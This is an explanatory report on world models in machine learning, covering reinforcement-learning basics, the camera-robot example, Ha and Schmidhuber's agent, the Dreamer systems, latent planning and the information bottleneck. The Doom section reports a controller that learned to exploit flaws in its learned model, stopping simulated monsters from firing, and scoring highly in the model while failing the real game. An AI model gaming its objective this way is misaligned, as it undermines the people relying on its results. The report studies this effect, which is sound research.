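# World models and specialised associations: what it means for a learning system to compress and predict, and what kinds of training produce it

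## Background: agents, observations and the idea of an inner model

In machine learning, a world model is a learned system that compresses what an agent senses into a small internal state and predicts from that state what the agent will sense later. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. An agent can also do well without a world model by learning specialised associations, each of which maps one kind of input directly to an output and serves one task. For example, a driver may brake at a red light without picturing the cross traffic. Researchers disagree about whether present-day neural networks acquire world models or specialised associations, and about what in their training determines which they acquire.

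### The agent and its environment

Much of the work on world models describes behaviour in terms taken from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes this process as a loop in discrete time steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. One step later the environment has moved to a new state and returned a reward, which is a single number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one.

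Here, a state is the set of facts about the environment that, together with the agent's action, determines the probabilities of what happens next. Once the state is known, the earlier history adds no information about what happens next. The environment's behaviour is therefore fully described by one function, p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s.

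Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is whether its battery is high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, go and recharge. If it searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α and drops to low with probability 1 − α. If it searches with a low battery, the battery runs out with probability 1 − β, which gives a reward of −3. Each can gives a reward of 1. A table of ten rows describes this environment completely. The policy, the rule by which the agent picks its next action, can be just as small. For example, the robot could search whenever the battery is high and recharge whenever it is low.

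*Introduction*, the textbook's opening chapter, compares a policy to what psychologists call stimulus–response associations, but adds that a policy may also involve heavy computation, such as a search through possible futures. The chapter calls a method model-based if it plans with a model of the environment, and model-free if it learns only by trial and error.

In the soda-can example, the designers give the robot its state, so it doesn't have to construct one from raw sensor readings. Sutton and Barto say they mostly set aside the question of how an agent might do this, and world models are one answer to it.

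### A robot with a camera

Suppose a robot is in a building of 100 cells, arranged ten by ten. It faces north, east, south or west, and at each step it can move forward one cell, turn left, turn right or stay put. Its only sensor is a colour camera of 64 by 64 pixels with three values per pixel, so each image holds 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. Each image is an observation, which means whatever the robot's sensors deliver at one moment. With 256 brightness levels per number, each image takes 98,304 bits to store.

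The robot's column, row and heading have 400 possible combinations, so nine bits are enough to record them. Yet they determine most of what the camera will show next. If the robot is in column 3, row 7, facing north, and moves forward with no wall in the way, it ends up in column 3, row 8, where the view is nearly the same every time.

It is only nearly the same, because someone may have switched off a lamp or moved a chair, or a person may be crossing the corridor. If such facts affect what happens next, they are also part of the state, and three numbers do not cover them. The layout of the walls never changes, so it can be part of the rule for how the state changes from one step to the next, rather than part of the state itself.

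The robot receives only pixels, never its column, row and heading. Agents in general receive observations rather than the state itself, as World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) explains. This is called partial observability. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) points out that agents in real environments rarely have complete information about the state, so they must act on partial information.

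Suppose two corridors in the building look identical from inside, but the charger is to the left of one and to the right of the other. A policy that uses only the current image must treat both corridors alike, so it cannot reliably turn towards the charger in both. The robot's history can distinguish the corridors, since it reached one through the kitchen and the other from the stairs.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general case in four lines:

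- sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ): the next state depends on the present state and the action.
- oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ): the observation depends on the present state.
- hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ): the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far.
- aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g): the policy π picks an action from the history and the task g.

The history keeps growing, but an agent that knows the first two rules does not need to store it. It can hold a probability for every possible state and revise those probabilities at each step. First it works out where each possible state would lead after the action it has just taken. Then it multiplies the probability of each resulting state by the probability of seeing the new image in that state, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

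Suppose the robot gives each of the two corridors a probability of 0.5 and moves forward. The new image shows an open door, which appears 90% of the time in the east corridor and 10% of the time in the west one. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.45 for east and 0.05 for west, so after rescaling the robot gives the east corridor 0.9. If position and heading were the whole state, 400 such probabilities would predict the future as well as the entire history would. But a robot that starts with only a camera knows neither rule, so it has to learn them or learn something that serves the same purpose.

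### Training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on an example. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

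The choice of loss depends on the task. For a network that predicts the robot's next image, the loss could be the average squared difference between the 12,288 predicted numbers and the 12,288 real ones. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to copy a human operator, and the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the action the operator took. This loss falls as the probability rises, from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right action, and the training program adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

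All of these measures score a network's outputs or their consequences, not how the network produces them. Two networks can therefore reach the same loss while working very differently inside. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the extreme example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program is always correct, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

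### Craik's small-scale model and Brooks's reply

The idea that a mind carries a working stand-in for its surroundings is older than artificial intelligence. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divided reasoning into three steps. A person translates some outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them by inference, and translates the result back into outside events. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will bear a train goes through these steps and gets, cheaply, the answer that building the bridge and sending a train over it would have given. (The learned systems of today have a rough counterpart for each step: an encoder, a dynamics model and a decoder.)

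Craik, a Scottish psychologist, thought that machines could do this as well. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea. It adds up oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the height of the tide at a given place. For Craik, a model had to work in the same way as the thing it modelled, in the respects that mattered at the moment, but it did not have to look like it.

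He then applied the idea to the nervous system. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. Including the actions matters because a forecast that ignores them cannot help the organism choose between two courses. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty. He also warned that any working model must break down somewhere, since it is not the thing it imitates.

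Early artificial intelligence researchers wrote inner models by hand. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used such a model to answer questions about blocks on a table. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, handcrafted models failed in more realistic settings.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, concluded that robots were better off without inner models. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

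Brooks supported the point with robots such as Herbert, which wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Herbert's can-finder turned the robot until the arm was in line with a can, but sent the arm no message. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and began to reach once the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can straight into the hand, the arm would retract as usual. Brooks saw this as an advantage, because a robot with no expectations about what comes next can use a lucky chance and adjust to sudden changes.

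Herbert is good evidence that a chain of associations can produce purposeful-looking behaviour in a cluttered office. But the chain works because the robot can sense each fact it depends on at the moment it matters, and a robot can't sense a charger behind two walls. Brooks's group faced this kind of task with a later robot, Toto, which had to travel to places that people chose by pressing buttons. Toto set aside a small unit of its control network for each landmark it recognised and linked the units of neighbouring landmarks, which gave it a map without a central data structure. To find its way, it spread a signal from the goal along those links. When the researchers added expectations based on recent context, Toto could also recover after getting lost.

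Brooks's objection therefore applies most strongly to a general-purpose, hand-written symbolic description of everything, and less to a compact model that a system learns from its own sensors, which is the kind that returned with neural networks.

### What researchers mean by "world model"

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) did much to revive the term. They trained a large network, without labels or rewards, to form a "compressed spatial and temporal representation" of a game-like environment. They then trained a much smaller controller to act on the basis of it. The label has spread a long way since. In October 2026 Zhu still found its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and a month later *WorldFoundry* (2026) listed the lack of a precise, shared definition as a fundamental obstacle to research. At least five uses are current:

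- In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned account of how the state changes under the agent's actions, usually with a predictor of reward attached, and the agent plans with it.
- In computer vision, the term often means a generator of video or 3D scenes. World Labs, a company that builds such systems, distinguishes renderers, which output pixels for people to look at, from simulators, which output states, and planners, which output actions. A renderer's city can look flawless from the air and fall apart when someone tries to drive through it.
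- For language agents, it can mean a simulation in text of a website or a social situation.
- In the study of what goes on inside networks, it can mean a record of the present state that a simple function, known as a probe, can read from a network's internal activity. Li and colleagues define it this way and leave the effects of actions aside. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network holds the robot's place on a floor plan.
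- Zhu's own definition is the broadest. It takes in any learned representation that captures an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

The confusion has practical consequences. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, observe that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether it improves performance on a task, so strong results by one standard are not comparable with results by the other. A survey that shares Ha and Schmidhuber's title, *World Models* (2026), describes how a video generator can be called a world model for producing realistic footage even if it ignores actions. By contrast, a lightweight model that supports good planning may seem too narrow to be called one.

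*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) objects that World Labs' scheme sorts systems by their outputs, even though a single internal representation could produce pixels, states and actions. The paper defines a world model by what it does internally, which is to compress the state transitions of the physical world within a limited computational budget.

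This report uses "world model" in a sense close to theirs and to Ha and Schmidhuber's. A world model compresses observations into a small internal summary, called a latent state, and uses it to predict future observations. If an agent is acting, the predictions depend on its actions. The camera robot's world model, for example, would compress 12,288 input numbers into a handful and use those to predict the image after a left turn. A video generator with no compact state does not meet this definition. Neither does a network that cannot predict where the robot will be next, even if a probe can read the robot's current position from it. A finding in Li and colleagues' sense therefore establishes only part of what this definition requires.

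### Two questions

If the robot has learned to reach a charger in one corner of the building and never fails, its network may contain a world model from which it works out the way. It could just as well contain a few hundred associations, such as turning left at a red door or going straight on where the floor is dark. Many of these would be heuristics, associations that work in many cases of one kind but fail outside them. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that language models appeared to learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that need not agree with one another, although prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever held that there was a small-scale model of the world somewhere inside.

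The two networks would behave alike on the robot's usual routes. How does a world model differ from a large enough collection of specialised associations, and how could we detect the difference?

The other question is what would make training produce the model when either solution lowers the loss. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) studies this problem theoretically and describes the experimental findings so far as mixed. The answer must lie in training pressures, which are the features of the goals, environment, data, objective or architecture that make training favour one internal solution over another. A charger that always stands in the same corner puts little pressure on the robot to learn more than the routes there. If the charger stood in a different cell every morning, those routes would soon stop leading to it.

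## How a compress-then-predict model works

A world model gives the camera robot learned substitutes for the state and for the environment's rules. It has three parts:

- zₜ = enc(hₜ): the encoder turns the history of observations and actions into the latent state z.
- zₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | zₜ, aₜ): the dynamics model gives the probabilities of the next latent state from the present one and the action.
- oₜ ~ p(· | zₜ): the decoder gives the probabilities of an observation from the latent state.

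The formulas for the dynamics model and the decoder have the same form as the environment's rules, with z in place of the true state s. But z need not equal s. Its numbers can mix column and heading in any way that still gives correct predictions.

The encoder takes the whole history, as it also does in Zhu's formulation, because two different corridors can look the same in a single image. Many encoders avoid reprocessing that history at every step by computing zₜ from the previous latent state, the last action and the new image, so z retains information from earlier steps.

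### One prediction

Suppose the robot's latent state has 400 possible values, one for each combination of column, row and heading. A learned latent state would not have these labels. The encoder has placed the robot in column 3, row 7, facing north, and the robot is about to move forward. The dynamics model gives a probability of 0.97 to column 3, row 8, and 0.03 to staying put, because the wheels sometimes slip. The decoder then turns "column 3, row 8, facing north" into 12,288 predicted pixel values.

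To predict further ahead, the model feeds its predicted latent state back into the dynamics model along with another action. This requires no camera image, and it requires the decoder only if someone wants to see the result. Researchers call such a chain of predictions a rollout.

### The training loss

The training program adjusts all three parts on recorded sequences of images and actions. A common loss for each step is:

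Lₜ = −ln p(oₜ | zₜ) + β · KL( q(zₜ | hₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) )

Here q(zₜ | hₜ) is the encoder's output, which in models of this kind is a probability for each possible latent state rather than a single value.

The term −ln p(oₜ | zₜ) is the reconstruction error. It is small when the decoder, given the encoder's latent state, assigns a high probability to the real image. With a simple decoder, the error equals half the sum of the squared differences between reconstructed and real pixel values, plus a constant.

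The KL term penalises information the encoder adds from the new image, and the number β sets the weight of that penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q · ln(q/p) over all latent states. It measures how far the encoder's probabilities (q), which take the new image into account, are from the dynamics model's probabilities (p), which do not.

If the robot reaches row 8 and the encoder is certain of it, the divergence is ln(1/0.97), or 0.03 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the wheels slip, it is ln(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats. If someone switches the robot on in an unknown place, all 400 states are equally likely beforehand and the divergence is ln 400, or 6 nats. Information that the dynamics model could predict therefore adds almost nothing to the divergence, and most of it comes from surprises.

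A lamp in the scene illustrates the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose the lamp is off half the time, and switching it off lowers every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If z does not record whether the lamp is on, the decoder's best prediction is halfway between light and dark, which is wrong by 0.05 on all 12,288 numbers. This adds 12,288 × 0.05² / 2, or about 15 nats, to the loss at every step. Recording the lamp's state adds at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, and almost nothing on later steps if the lamp rarely changes. With β at 1, training therefore favours a latent state that includes the lamp.

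A random flicker of the same strength on one pixel gives the opposite result. Recording it would reduce the loss by 0.004 nats per step but add 0.7 nats each time, so the model leaves it out. The loss therefore favours facts that affect many pixels and are easy to predict, and the model may also leave out a tiny warning light that matters a great deal to the robot.

Both terms are needed, because the reconstruction error alone would not make the latent states predictable, and the information cost alone would let the encoder output the same latent state for every image. The dynamics model would predict that state perfectly, but it would carry no information about the images. When β = 1, the sum of the two terms over a sequence is an upper bound on −ln of the probability the model gives to the recorded images. Lowering this sum tends to make the recording more probable under the model and lets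 a suitable code store it in fewer bits, so predicting the recording well and compressing it well are the same task here.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's agent

*World Models* (2018) describes the first well-known compress-then-predict system, whose parts are easier to see than those of its successors. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was the first paper to make training inside a latent space work at scale on pixels. Schmidhuber had proposed the underlying arrangement of a controller and a model in 1990.

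Ha and Schmidhuber began with a racing game that generates a new track for each trial and rewards the car for covering as much of it as possible in little time. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and, in *World Models*, trained three parts one after another:

- V, for vision, was an autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained together to reproduce their input. It compressed each 64-by-64 colour frame into 32 numbers and had about 4.3 million weights.
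- M, for memory, was a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step. From the 32 numbers and the action, it predicted the probabilities of the next 32. It had about 422,000 weights.
- C, the controller, computed steering, acceleration and braking as a weighted sum of V's 32 numbers and M's internal state. It had just 867 weights.

The researchers trained V and M without the rewards. Because C was small, they could train it with an evolution strategy, which tries many settings of the weights and draws new ones near those that scored best.

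The car-racing game counts as solved at an average score of 900 over 100 trials. A controller that saw only the output of the compression model (V) averaged 632, and its car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding the internal state of the prediction model (M) raised the average to 906. The best earlier entry on the public leaderboard averaged 838.

In a later reproduction of *World Models*, a recurrent network with random, untrained weights was enough for a good racing strategy. A single frame does not show how fast the car is moving, but even a random recurrent network retains some trace of earlier frames. The racing score therefore shows that the controller benefited from memory, but it doesn't show that the controller needed a network trained to predict.

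In the experiment with the shooting game Doom, unlike the racing one, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside M's predictions, which they called a dream. The player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps, and an average of 750 counts as success. V compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and M learned to predict both the next frame and the player's death, so it could replace the game during training. After training, the controller survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

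Their early attempts failed because the controller learned tricks that worked in M but not in Doom. It found ways of moving that kept M's monsters from ever firing, or that made a fireball vanish as it formed. M had learned from random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and the search for high scores led the controller to those situations. The controller also had access to M's internal state, which made the flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

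The remedy was to add randomness to M's predictions through a setting called temperature. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average survival inside the model | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores inside the model did worse in the real game than random actions, which last 210 steps. At the lowest temperature, M predicted only one kind of future, in which monsters don't shoot. Too much randomness also hurts, because the simulated game becomes too hard to learn from. The results also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 556 steps at a temperature of 1.15.

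### The Dreamer line

V's loss did not include M's prediction error, so training did not push V to make the 32 numbers predictable. Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents instead train the encoder, dynamics model and decoder together on a loss like the one above.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, whose latent state has a recurrent part that carries memory and a part drawn at random from learned probabilities. The reconstruction term also covers the reward and whether the episode continues. The information penalty appears twice. One copy, with a weight of 1, moves the dynamics model towards the encoder, and the other, with a weight of 0.1, moves the encoder towards the dynamics model. The dynamics model therefore adjusts more than the encoder, which gives up little detail to make the latent state more predictable. Neither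 copy has any effect below 1 nat, which guards against the encoder giving every image the same latent state.

DreamerV3 learns its policy from imagined experience. Starting from a latent state in its recorded experience, it chooses an action, predicts the next latent state and reward, and repeats this for 16 steps. The policy network, called the actor, becomes more likely to choose actions that led to more predicted reward than expected. When it acts in the environment, DreamerV3 samples an action from the actor without looking ahead.

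Sixteen steps are few for a task that takes thousands, so a second network, the critic, estimates the reward that will follow the end of the rollout. DreamerV3 multiplies future rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay. A reward 231 steps away therefore keeps half its weight, so the critic has to account for rewards far beyond the rollout.

With the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks, from robot locomotion to Atari games. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a hand-designed series of lessons, which earlier programs had relied on. Minecraft's worlds are randomly generated, and a player has to make a series of tools before they can collect a diamond.

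*Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) calls training in latent imagination the standard in model-based reinforcement learning. It criticises Dreamer for following only one sampled latent state in each rollout, even if the situation allows several quite different futures. The paper tests following many latent states in parallel and keeping incompatible futures as separate hypotheses.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a much larger model. Like the 2018 model, it trains its autoencoder first. The autoencoder's 400 million weights then stay fixed while a dynamics model with 1.6 billion weights learns to predict its outputs. A narrow layer between the encoder and decoder, rather than a KL penalty, limits how much information gets through. For Minecraft, the encoder turns a frame of 640 by 360 pixels, or 691,200 numbers,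 into 256 tokens, each a short list of numbers. Training also hides up to 90% of the image patches from the encoder.

The dynamics model of Dreamer 4 generates the next frame's tokens by removing noise. During training, the network receives the real tokens mixed with random numbers, along with the earlier frames and the actions, and learns to recover the clean tokens. To predict, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. Models of this type typically use 64 or more, and cutting the baseline model from 64 passes to four nearly tripled its error. Training the network to remove more noise in each pass restored most of the quality. Together with other changes, this allowed the model to run at about 21 frames per second on a single graphics processor, slightly faster than the game's 20.

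The researchers then had people play inside the model, giving each a task such as building a wall or rowing a boat. Players could complete 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to fill in large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

Dreamer 4's main test was to obtain diamonds without practising in the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, first by predicting the video, then by copying the players' actions, and finally by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. In 1,000 one-hour games, it made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and obtained diamonds 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is low, and the agent was given a fixed series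 of prompts for the intermediate goals, but experienced players need about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to find a diamond. Training inside its own predictions also produced better results than copying alone, and the improvement was larger for items that were harder to obtain.

Most of what the dynamics model learned came from video alone. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model's predictions of what an action would do scored 85% or 100% of what they scored with actions for all the hours, depending on the measure of image quality. The model could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had never received any action data, at 76% and 80% of the full score. A model that only matched familiar images to familiar outcomes would probably not be able to do this.

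Dreamer 4, however, predicts from a window of the last 192 compressed frames rather than condensing its past into a single small state. The window covers 9.6 seconds of play in roughly 49,000 tokens, so the model loses whatever has been out of sight for longer.

### Trying out action sequences

An agent can also use its model when it decides what to do, by predicting where different sequences of actions would lead and choosing the best. The camera robot has four actions, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of ten steps. That is too many to check at every turn, so planners check only a sample of them.

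Planners commonly use the cross-entropy method. The planner draws some action sequences at random, runs each through the dynamics model and scores the results. It then shifts its sampling towards the best few and draws again. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for navigation. The agent receives a picture of the goal and encodes it as z_goal. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final predicted latent state and z_goal, so it needs no decoder. For robot arms, where sampling whole sequences of joint movements works less well, the paper uses a separate network to generate a path of latent states and another to infer the action that leads from each state to the next.

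Planning suits an agent whose goals change, since a new goal requires only a new picture. A policy trained in imagination chooses actions immediately, but it is fitted to the reward it was trained on. Planning takes more computation for each decision, and extreme compression reduces that computation.

*Planning in 8 Tokens* introduces CompACT, which encodes an image in 8 or 16 tokens. Each token is one of about 2¹⁶ symbols and so takes about 16 bits, which means an image takes about 128 or 256 bits. A raw 224-by-224 colour image has about 1.2 million bits, so encoding it in 8 tokens compresses it by a factor of more than 9,000. The decoder makes this possible by generating plausible texture that the tokens do not specify.

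In the navigation test, the planner considers 80 straight paths of eight steps, each covering two seconds, and simulates each path three times because the predictions are random. That takes 80 × 8 × 3 = 1,920 runs of the dynamics model. These runs took 177 seconds with a standard autoencoder at 784 tokens per image, and 1.3 seconds with CompACT at 16 tokens. Turning the final predictions back into images for scoring took another 3.9 seconds, so planning took about five seconds in total. That is still too slow for a robot to react to a person stepping into its path, though scoring in latent space removes the decoding time.

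CompACT's compression does not seem to discard much of what the robot needs. When a network had to infer a robot arm's movement from two consecutive images, it explained 72% of the variation in movement using CompACT's 16 tokens per image and 68% using another encoder's 256. In a simulated lifting task, both encoders had a 56% success rate, but CompACT's plans took fewer steps.

*Planning in 8 Tokens* also proves that the smallest code sufficient for choosing the best action carries as many bits as the action itself. The proof reaches this minimum by using the best action as the code. An encoder that did this would be a specialised association and could not predict anything. The minimum therefore applies to a fixed task, and a model meant for many goals has to keep more information.

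### How errors build up

All these uses depend on rollouts, in which the model's output becomes its next input. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets all 50 steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 200 steps, the probability falls to about 13%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, the probability of getting 50 steps right is about 95%.

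The 61% is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent. Once the predicted robot is in the wrong corridor, every later image is wrong too, and the model may be working from latent states unlike any in its training, where it is less accurate. Other errors disappear. A robot that drives towards a wall ends up at the wall even if the model was wrong about its starting point by a cell. Planning makes the effect of errors worse, because the sequence with the best predicted score is often one that the model scores too highly, as with the vanishing fireballs.

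In an experiment similar to the robot example, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested which part of the model causes prediction errors in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*. They built mazes with fixed layouts in which the same actions always lead to the same images. One model was given the true position and heading and predicted those. Another, with the same architecture, used latent states from an ordinary autoencoder. Over 63 steps, the first model's error stayed close to zero, while the second's grew quickly.

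The cause seems to be how the latent states are arranged. An autoencoder trained on pixels puts two pink walls close together in latent space even if they are at opposite ends of the maze, so a small error in the latent state can move the prediction from one to the other. In long rollouts, the model appeared to jump between distant places that looked alike, and could keep producing views of a single-coloured wall for thousands of frames.

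Xia and colleagues let the encoder use several recent frames and added two terms to its loss. One pulls together latent states from the same short stretch of movement, and the other spreads out those from different stretches so that they don't all collapse to one point. Errors then grew much more slowly with all three dynamics models they tried. A probe also read the true position more accurately from the new latent states, and in the smallest maze its error fell from 0.082 to 0.031. The model with the true position still did much better, and the experiment covers only simple, unchanging environments.

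Other remedies leave the latent space alone:

- The agent can keep rollouts short. At 99% accuracy per step, a 16-step rollout like DreamerV3's is entirely right 85% of the time, and the critic covers the rest.
- It can replan. After carrying out the first action of a plan, the agent encodes the real new image and plans again from there, which discards accumulated error.
- Researchers can accustom the model to flawed input. Dreamer 4 trains on noisy histories and adds a little noise to its own past frames when predicting. CompACT's planner similarly hides 20% of the tokens in its history.
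- They can keep the policy close to familiar behaviour. Dreamer 4's loss penalises a policy for straying far from the one it copied from human players, so it is less likely to end up where the model is wrong.
- The agent can collect new data with its improved policy and retrain the model on it. Ha and Schmidhuber recommended this for harder tasks, and DreamerV3 does it throughout training. Dreamer 4, which had to learn from a fixed recording, could not.

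### Interactive video models

The systems above predict images mostly to train the latent state, but in interactive video models the images are the product. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through. It produces each frame from the description, the user's actions and the frames so far. It generates 24 frames per second at 720p, or about 66 million numbers every second. Scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes, and the model's visual memory reaches back about one minute.

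The driverless-car company Waymo built the Waymo World Model (2026) on Genie 3 to simulate driving. The model produces laser-scanner readings as well as camera images.

Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026, and added sound and guidance from Google's Gemini models, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that continuous interaction is limited to around a minute and that objects and details can drift over time, more so in longer sessions. Errors still accumulate, even though the images are more realistic.

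Little is public about how these systems compress what they generate. Xia and colleagues cite Genie 3 as an example of the usual design, in which an autoencoder produces latent states and a second network predicts how they change. The announcements of Genie 3 and Genie 4 do not give the size of any latent state. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 must take account of a past that grows with every frame, and that it builds no explicit 3D representation of the scene. A minute of video contains 1,440 frames. The published descriptions are compatible with two possibilities. The model may use a compressed copy of each frame, in which case it compresses images without condensing the scene into a small state. Or it may have learned to keep only the layout and the objects, which would be much closer to the robot's nine bits.

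## What the compressed state must keep, and whether it must predict raw detail

A latent state can hold anything from the nine bits of the robot's position and heading to the 98,304 bits of a full camera image. What it needs to hold depends on whether it is used to redraw the present image, predict later images, or only predict how much reward a plan will bring.

### Predictive sufficiency

A latent state is predictively sufficient if, given that state and the coming actions, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future:

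p(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | hₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) = p(oₜ₊₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ | zₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

The left side predicts the next k observations from the whole history hₜ, and the right side predicts them from zₜ alone. The two predictions must match for every k and every sequence of actions. An encoder that uses only the current image fails this test in the two corridors that look alike, because only the history distinguishes them.

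The robot's list of 400 probabilities, called a belief state, is sufficient if position and heading are the whole state. It can still contain more than prediction requires. Suppose the building has two floors that look identical, and robots cannot use the stairs. One robot gives the upper floor a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their belief states differ, but both should expect the same images after the same actions.

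Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to all future observations under every sequence of actions, so histories that differ only in the floor share a causal state. No sufficient summary can be coarser than this, because an encoder that merged two causal states would make the same prediction for histories that give different probabilities to future observations.

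A predictive state representation describes the robot's situation as a list of the probabilities that chosen tests will succeed. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "move forward and see an open door". In the earlier example, an open door appears 90% of the time in the east corridor and 10% of the time in the west one. If the robot gives the east corridor a probability of 0.9, the test succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The 0.9 can also be calculated from the 0.82, so the test probability can replace the belief about corridors. In an environment with n hidden states, the probabilities of at most n well-chosen tests are enough to calculate the probability of every other test. Training can compare test probabilities with what the robot observes, but it can't check the belief about corridors this way because the camera images don't show which corridor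 is which.

A latent state can also be sufficient for predicting only part of the future. Fu and colleagues require theirs to predict the robot's physical state, such as its joint positions, as accurately as the full history would. That requirement alone would let the encoder discard the colour of the walls.

### The information bottleneck

A summary is either sufficient or not, but a system with little memory also needs to know which facts to give up first. The information bottleneck expresses this as a trade-off:

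minimise I(past; z) − β I(z; future)

- The past is everything the agent has observed and done, including the current image.
- The future is the observations to come, for given actions.
- I(X; Y) is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent.
- I(past; z) is therefore the amount of the past that z retains, and I(z; future) is how much z reveals about what comes next.
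- β is the number of bits of memory that one bit of foresight is worth. (In the training loss of the previous section, β instead set the price of information.)

The encoder computes z from the past, so z cannot contain more information about the future than about the past. So if β is 1 or less, storing information never improves the objective, and a constant z is optimal. A fact that takes one bit to store and provides a tenth of a bit of information about the future is worth keeping only if β exceeds 10. As β grows very large, the best z approaches the causal state, which keeps all the information the past contains about the future in the fewest bits.

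### A screen of static and a wall clock

Suppose a screen of random static fills a quarter of the robot's view, or 3,072 of the 12,288 numbers. Each number takes one of 256 values at random, so the static in the current image contains 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits. None of these bits help predict the next image. Recording the static would raise the bottleneck's total by 24,576 at any β, so the best z omits it.

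A wall clock with an hour hand and a minute hand has 720 readings, so recording one takes 9.5 bits. The present reading determines all later ones, so as long as the robot will see the clock again, recording it also provides 9.5 bits of foresight. With β at 5, recording the reading changes the total by 9.5 − 5 × 9.5 = −38. Recording the robot's position and heading, which takes 8.6 bits, changes it by about −35. By this measure, the clock reading is worth slightly more than the robot's own position and heading, even if no errand depends on the time.

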